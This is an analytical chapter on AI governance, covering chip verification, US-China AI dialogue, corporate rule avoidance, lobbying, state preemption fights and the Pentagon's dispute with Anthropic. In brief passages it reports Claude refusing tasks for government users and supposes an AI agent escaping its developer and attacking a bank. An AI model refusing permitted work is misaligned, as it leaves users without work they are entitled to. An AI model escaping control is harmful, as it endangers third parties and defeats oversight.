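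Counting chips doesn't reveal what they are doing. A data centre looks much the same whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the model in training. A developer would give inspectors a record of the whole run, and they would repeat randomly chosen parts to see whether they reached the same snapshots. If a developer had falsified 5% of the record, repeating 60 parts would catch it with a probability of

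1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%.

Inspectors need to check only a small sample of chips, provided that they know about all of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, examines how states could oversee, while protecting companies' secrets, development that uses thousands of advanced chips. It identifies six largely independent layers of checking. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Using several layers would protect against the failure of one, but at the time some of the technology did not exist, and nobody had tested other parts against a determined state.

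Hidden chips are a more basic difficulty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers have already brought hundreds of thousands of chips into China. A state that left 1,000 H100s undeclared could break MIRI's limit within a month, using about 1.4 megawatts, which an ordinary commercial building could hide. A limit of 10^26 would be much easier to verify, since a secret run would need a hundred times as many chips to exceed it in the same time. But it would let developers train any model that needed less computing power, however capable the model was. Negotiators would therefore have to weigh how easily they can verify a limit against how well it prevents the danger.

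No method proposed so far can reliably detect a better algorithm, a copied set of model weights, or an existing model that a developer has improved with many small training runs. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that some of these detection problems may have no technical solution. An agreement that did not cover these three cases could still slow the largest projects.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed deterrence as a substitute for inspection. States would discourage one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects that came closest to it, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by striking data centres. The main objection is that nobody knows how close a project must come before it should be sabotaged. A government that can't see inside a rival's project may attack a harmless one or wait too long, and either mistake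 could start a war between nuclear powers.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments' first agreement about AI was narrow. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). China had not made that statement before. The agreement is also the kind of promise that Downs and colleagues describe, since neither government had announced any wish to give AI control of its nuclear weapons.

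President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 led to plans for a formal dialogue on AI, as South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported. At a summit in Washington in September, the two countries established the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The official texts, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, are almost identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese one calls it AI.

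Trump prefers the name "super intelligence" because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House uses the new name for all AI, while researchers use "superintelligence" for systems that far surpass people, which nobody has publicly released. A joint promise in a treaty to keep super intelligence under control might therefore cover every chatbot or no existing system.

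The incident channel may be useful even without a treaty. If an AI agent escapes from an American company and attacks a Chinese bank, a prompt warning could keep Beijing from mistaking it for a deliberate attack. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that either side should be able to send such warnings quickly. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public details about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Each government also has a reason to stay silent, because a warning would reveal to its rival what its models can do and how badly its companies had controlled them. Even if one side uses the channel, the other may not answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

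Neither side promised to slow down. After the September summit, Trump told reporters that the "United States of America is not going to be putting on brakes," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the United States was ahead by a year or more and that China wanted to stop American progress. At the White House, Xi had said the two countries shared a responsibility to keep AI under human control, but DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* reported that analysts expected competition to keep any agreements symbolic.

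Before the next summit, Bessent said the dialogue aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good methods for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up the direct channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after Washington tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. Their governments then gave different accounts of what they had agreed.

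The American account is more specific. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders had agreed to establish minimum guardrails, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side would launch a major military operation without human involvement.

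The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reported Xi's view that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure it always remains under human control. This is broader than Bessent's version because it also applies to civilian AI, but it does not commit China to any specific action. Xi's reported remark does not mention military operations.

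The accounts are compatible, and the leaders may well have agreed on the military rule that Bessent described. But it is hard to hold one country to a promise known mainly from the other's description. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. A commander is "involved" whether they examine each target chosen by AI or approve a list of a thousand. Bessent also said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition. That is probably why it was possible, since neither country has to give up any progress.

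### Whether rivals can agree to slow down

Sceptics think the United States and China cannot reach a deeper agreement as long as both governments expect AI to decide which of them is stronger. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. If that pattern holds, the two countries will agree on hotlines and on preventing terrorists from using AI, but will continue to race.

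The opposing view is that an uncontrollable AI system would threaten both countries whoever built it. Neither could protect itself by building it first, so each gains directly from the other's restraint. The Cold War arms treaties show that governments that hate and distrust each other can still make agreements if they can check compliance.

Much of the disagreement is about how great the danger is and how far ahead the United States is. Suppose that winning the race safely is worth 10 to a country, losing it safely −4, a catastrophe −20 and a joint slowdown 1. If d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, two evenly matched countries can each expect 3 − 23d from racing, so both prefer the slowdown once d is above about 9%. A country that thinks it has an 80% chance of winning expects 7.2 − 27.2d and prefers the slowdown only once d is above about 23%. The numbers are invented, but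 they illustrate why a government that believes it is far ahead needs more convincing than its rival to accept a slowdown.

Evidence of a serious danger could move both governments towards a slowdown. A narrower gap between them could move the one that is ahead, though it could also make the race more reckless in the meantime. A government that dismisses the warnings as a hoax, as DNA India reports Trump has done, won't respond to this kind of calculation.

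Developing ways to verify an AI agreement may take longer than it takes governments to decide they want one. If monitoring devices need three years of design and testing, and the American and Chinese governments become alarmed in 2028 without having started, they will have to trust each other or keep racing until 2031. Engineers in both countries could begin that work before their governments agree on any limit, and neither country would have to slow its AI development in the meantime.

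## How constraints are avoided, weakened or reversed

The condition c ≤ pF + N describes only when a developer will obey a fixed rule. Developers can also arrange their work so that a rule doesn't apply to them, or spend money trying to change it. Governments sometimes even penalize a company for being careful.

### Ways around a rule

Many rules apply only when a company offers a model to others, so the simplest way to avoid them is to keep the model in-house. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would not release anything that good at mathematics for several months. OpenAI gave no sign that it was waiting to avoid regulation, but a company can use such a model in its own research before release, a practice called internal deployment. The preamble to the EU's AI Act excludes models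 used only for internal processes, as long as these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but doesn't restrict the use itself. Yet the Hugging Face attack showed that models can harm outsiders while their developer is still testing them.

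Companies can also stay just below a legal threshold. French companies with 50 or more employees have many extra legal duties, and the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in 2016 that an unusual number stay just under 50. In AI, the threshold is usually an amount of computing power. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models reportedly fell below California's threshold, but that may be only because smaller models are cheaper to run. Nvidia is a clearer case, because it redesigned its chips for China to fit the American limits. California's law closes two gaps. It counts the computing power used to refine a model after the first training run, and it adds up the revenue of affiliated companies, so a developer can't escape the heavier duties by splitting into two companies.

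A company that finds a market too strict can leave it. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next models that handle images as well as text from the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulators. The licence it published that September did not let developers based in the EU use these models, although Europeans could still use products that companies elsewhere had built with them. A company that leaves a market loses sales, so threatening to leave may be more useful than leaving. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, which lawmakers were still negotiating. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave.

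A company can avoid a country's rules by moving the regulated activity abroad while still serving customers there. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe in *AI regulation* how Google scanned books for its Google Books service in the United States, where copyright law has a broad exception for fair use. Europeans could search the scanned books, but the copying happened outside the reach of European copyright law. AI developers can also train their models abroad. In 2025 the picture agency Getty Images dropped the main part of its London lawsuit against Stability AI, which makes an image generator, because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain.

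In Lancieri and colleagues' model, a government that sees companies evading its law can tolerate this or extend the law to conduct abroad. The EU chose to extend its law, and under the AI Act's preamble any company selling a general-purpose model in the EU should respect European copyright rules, wherever it trained the model. The US did something similar in November 2026 with its rule on renting chips to Chinese developers overseas. Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is fairly rare even among digital companies, partly because companies expect governments to respond like this. But they note that a country can attract companies by offering lax rules, as Ireland has done within the EU, and then has a reason to resist any tightening.

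Once a developer releases a model's weights, a government cannot withdraw the model by acting against the developer, even if it acts quickly. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the company's app disappeared from Italian app stores. The weights of its R1 model remained available to download, and companies in other countries ran their own copies. DeepSeek had published the weights before the order, and there is no reason to think it did so to escape Italian law, but no order to the company could have recalled the copies.

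### Lobbying and election spending

Changing a rule can be cheaper than obeying it. Suppose a proposed law would cost the industry $5 billion. A $100 million campaign against it is worthwhile if it lowers the law's chance of passing by more than 2 percentage points.

Federal lobbying costs much less than that. According to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million from July to September 2026, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the total higher, at $7.5 million, and found that each company had set a quarterly record. Infobae attributes the difference to the companies' accounting methods. By the group's count, the three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, half of it in 2026.

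AI companies also lobby for reasons other than stopping rules. OpenAI asked for antitrust protection when competitors share information, which would make joint safety work less risky, and Anthropic's lobbying filing lists a bill on chip export controls. But *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the companies were trying to deter regulation as much as to win government support.

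Much more money went into the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees (groups that raise money for campaigns), wanted a single national approach to AI regulation. Public First backed candidates who favoured stricter oversight. The figures in the table come from *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News, 2026) and *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

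| Donor | Amount | Main recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI) | About $224 million | Republicans in Texas |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz (investors) | $116 million | Mainly Republicans, partly through Leading the Future |
| Meta | $65 million announced | Its own committees, for state elections |
| Greg Brockman (OpenAI) and Anna Brockman | $50 million | Mainly Republicans, partly through Leading the Future |
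| Anthropic | About $40 million | Public First |

Musk's money in particular was probably about much more than AI.

The industry's clearest win was against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's RAISE Act. A committee funded mostly by Leading the Future spent over $8 million to keep him out of Congress, and he lost his primary in June. The industry did worse in general elections. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost in a state Trump had carried by 18 points. By late October the two main networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept described in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). In September Brockman had backed out of giving another $25 million, according to the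 Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

Win rates are a poor measure of what this money bought. Many of the industry's winning candidates ran in safe seats and would have won anyway, while Graham ran in a year when Democrats won almost everywhere. Election results also don't show when a legislator quietly drops an AI bill to avoid Bores's fate. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, believes the purpose of the spending was to intimidate legislators in this way.

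### Attempts to override state laws

Leading the Future's main goal was preemption, meaning a national law or order that stops states from applying their own rules. Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, so preemption could remove the only binding American rules written for frontier AI, which are state laws.

| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI laws, in a tax bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
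| December 2025 | An executive order to sue states and withhold broadband money | The Justice Department formed a task force, but other steps stalled |
| March 2026 | A White House plan asking Congress to stop states regulating AI development | No legal force |
| June 2026 | A draft House bill to freeze state laws on AI development for three years | Its sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July |
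| July 2026 | A proposed Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement that federal rules override some state laws | Still a proposal in late November |

A president can't cancel a state law by order, but Colorado shows that pressure can lead a state to change one without a court ruling. xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026, before any judge had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a law based mainly on notices to the public. The privacy group EPIC said the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". Connecticut's governor, by contrast, signed a broad AI law that month, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, had asked for a veto. The dates come mainly from two 2026 Broadband Breakfast articles, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* and *Privacy Group EPIC Contends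 No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*.

The industry has a reasonable argument about the cost of state AI laws. States enacted 131 in 2025, according to the trade group CCIA, though that count includes AI laws of every kind. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argued that inconsistent rules hurt smaller businesses most and might lead some services to leave the strictest states, as Keith reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). CCIA also claims that federal preemption of state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but most of that is extra tax revenue based on the group's own assumptions about how fast people would adopt AI.

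Preemption doesn't necessarily weaken the rules. The June draft would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A 200-day violation could cost $200 million, whereas California's SB 53 allows $1 million. But states would have lost their power to respond to new dangers while preemption lasted. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told Keith's panel that "Three years is a lifetime in AI".

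The FRONTIER Act, the narrower bill, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would originally have barred states from imposing new requirements on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November its Democratic sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, proposed letting states demand more than the bill does. Her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January, which makes her version more likely. Under her version, developers would still have to follow the strictest state's rules, and the industry would lose much of what it wanted from a national law.

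### Delays in Europe

European governments have weakened their rules mostly by postponing them. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. That November the Commission proposed delaying its rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to delay the rules for most of these uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and to delay those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, until August 2028. The Commission had earlier dropped a proposed law that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue.

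The delay had a practical justification, because the technical standards needed for compliance weren't ready. It also left the rules for general-purpose models in place, so it did little for frontier developers directly. But it gave an advantage to companies that had waited, because those that had prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than they needed to. If compliance costs $10 million and a company can earn 8% a year by investing the money elsewhere, a 16-month delay is worth about $1 million to a company that did nothing. If companies expect further delays, fewer of them will prepare for the next deadline.

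### Whether safety rules protect large companies

So far the industry has appeared mainly as an opponent of regulation, but some critics accuse the largest developers of wanting it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and have it designed for their own benefit. Such regulatory capture is plausible in AI because many safety costs are roughly the same whatever a company's size. A $10 million audit would cost 0.02% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion, and 10% for one with revenue of $100 million.

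Europe's privacy law, which took effect in 2018, provides some evidence that a law can favour a large company even when large companies did not want it. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites soon cut the number of outside technology suppliers they used by about 15%. The market became more concentrated, and Google gained market share relative to its smaller rivals.

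David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, made the charge against Amodei's call for pacing. He also suggested that the developers feared being sued over a damaging cyberattack, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. AI Central applied the argument to the White House Accord, claiming that the six signatories already had all four layers of control, so a law based on the accord would cost them nothing while smaller developers would have to build everything from scratch. The claim that the signatories already had these controls is doubtful, because their own frameworks had promised little on internal audits and board risk committees. The claim about smaller developers is stronger, because the accord's text anticipates that governments may turn it into law, and companies that did not sign had no say in it.

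Lawmakers can protect competition by exempting small companies from the heaviest duties. SB 53 and the June draft both reserve these for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a start-up can train a frontier model and sell it for some time before they apply. This sacrifices some safety, since a small company's model may be just as dangerous. A threshold based only on computing power, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, covers a new rival as soon as it catches up.

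Election spending also counts against the simplest version of the charge, that large developers support regulation mainly to keep out competitors. The RAISE Act applies to large developers, so if that were its main effect, OpenAI's president should have welcomed Bores's election. Instead, he helped pay for the campaign against Bores. The charge fits Anthropic better, since it has consistently asked for regulation and would find many of the proposed rules easier to meet than its rivals would. But profit and sincere concern would both lead Anthropic to support these rules, so its support doesn't show which of them motivates it. A more useful test is whether a proposal would restrain Anthropic itself. Export controls on China restrain it very little, while a compulsory wait before it could use new models in its own research would restrain it a lot.

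### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to employ Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two, saying that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law wasn't written with AI in mind.

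On February 24, 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within a day. This account comes mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

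Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the broad measures were "illegal and baseless". The law in that case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and Lin found that an American company openly defending its contract terms was not an adversary. She also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. As evidence, she cited Hegseth's threat to declare Anthropic essential to national security and the Pentagon's continued talks with the company after the ban.

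On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in the other case. The second law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority also thought the Pentagon had reason to worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant hostile or deceptive conduct.

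The different wording of the two laws explains part of the conflict, but the courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. The Washington majority found that it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of Anthropic's opinions. The courts also emphasized different technical facts. The majority pointed to tasks Claude had refused to do for government users. The California order describes one such case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude and worked with Anthropic to fix the problem. In the version for national security agencies, Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its usage policy.

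Both rulings still apply, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic is void. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, as Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

The Pentagon's supporters have a serious point about who should decide how an army fights. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Even Lin agreed that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier, so the dispute is about whether it can also punish the one it rejects.

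The punishment makes it more expensive for other developers to insist on safety restrictions. Under an agreement of this size, a company would lose at most $200 million if a customer left over its terms. If refusing to change those terms also brings a 50% chance of losing $1 billion of other business, the expected loss rises to $700 million. National Law Review adds that the court's reasoning could apply to ordinary features such as software updates, which also let a supplier change a product after selling it. A developer that plans to sell to the Pentagon therefore has reason to leave safety restrictions out of its model from the start.

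Investors still backed Anthropic after the ban, and its reported valuation passed $900 billion. Some OpenAI and Google employees also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the case record in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A rival that drops its own restrictions to please the Pentagon may therefore lose the respect of its researchers.

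### The president's answer to calls for a slowdown

When the leading developers endorsed pacing AI development in September 2026, Trump rejected the idea within a day. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland. He conceded that "We can put guardrails" on AI but said critics were raising dangers that wouldn't happen, according to Mint's *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks, rejects call to slow development*. He later phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, during a conference and called the warnings a hoax. On social media, he asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy.

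One answer, as in the earlier two-company example, is that a company can gain from a rule that also binds its rival, even if following the same rule alone would ruin it. Trump's objection about China is harder to dismiss, because an American law would not bind Chinese developers. According to the newsletter writer Alberto, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times also criticized Amodei's plan, describing it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

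A president who opposes pacing is unlikely to support a legal limit or an antitrust exemption, or to negotiate a slowdown with China. Each company then has less reason to expect that its rivals will have to stop when it does. Companies can still slow down voluntarily, since Trump did not forbid it and Sacks told them they needed nobody's permission.

### What makes a rule last

Executive orders are easier to reverse than statutes because a president can revoke them alone. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers training models with more than 10^26 operations to report their safety tests to the government, and Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. From January 2027 Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, enough to block a federal law that would weaken state rules but fewer than the roughly 290 and 67 votes needed to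 override a presidential veto. Congress is therefore unlikely to displace existing state laws, strong or weak, in the next two years unless the two parties make a deal. States can still scale back their own laws, as Colorado did.

Public opinion favours regulation. In September 2025 Gallup found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly (Gold, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, 2025). In the 2026 exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. But that question combined two issues, and much of the anger in the campaign was about data centres and electricity bills. Politicians could respond by making technology companies pay more for power while leaving audits and incident reports as weak as they are. A serious accident would probably draw attention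 to safety, though public attention often fades before lawmakers finish their work.

Companies that benefit from a rule may defend it for longer than the public does. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, came to support an international limit on them in the 1980s, when it expected to sell the substitutes. Amodei opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 and called instead for a national transparency standard. CNA reported his argument that companies might stop voluntarily disclosing their safety practices as their models became more powerful. A developer that already pays for testing benefits if the law makes its rivals pay for it too, and auditors gain customers. Critics call these same interests regulatory capture. Companies that have built their business around a rule will resist its repeal, but they may also resist changes that would make it stricter or easier for newcomers to meet.
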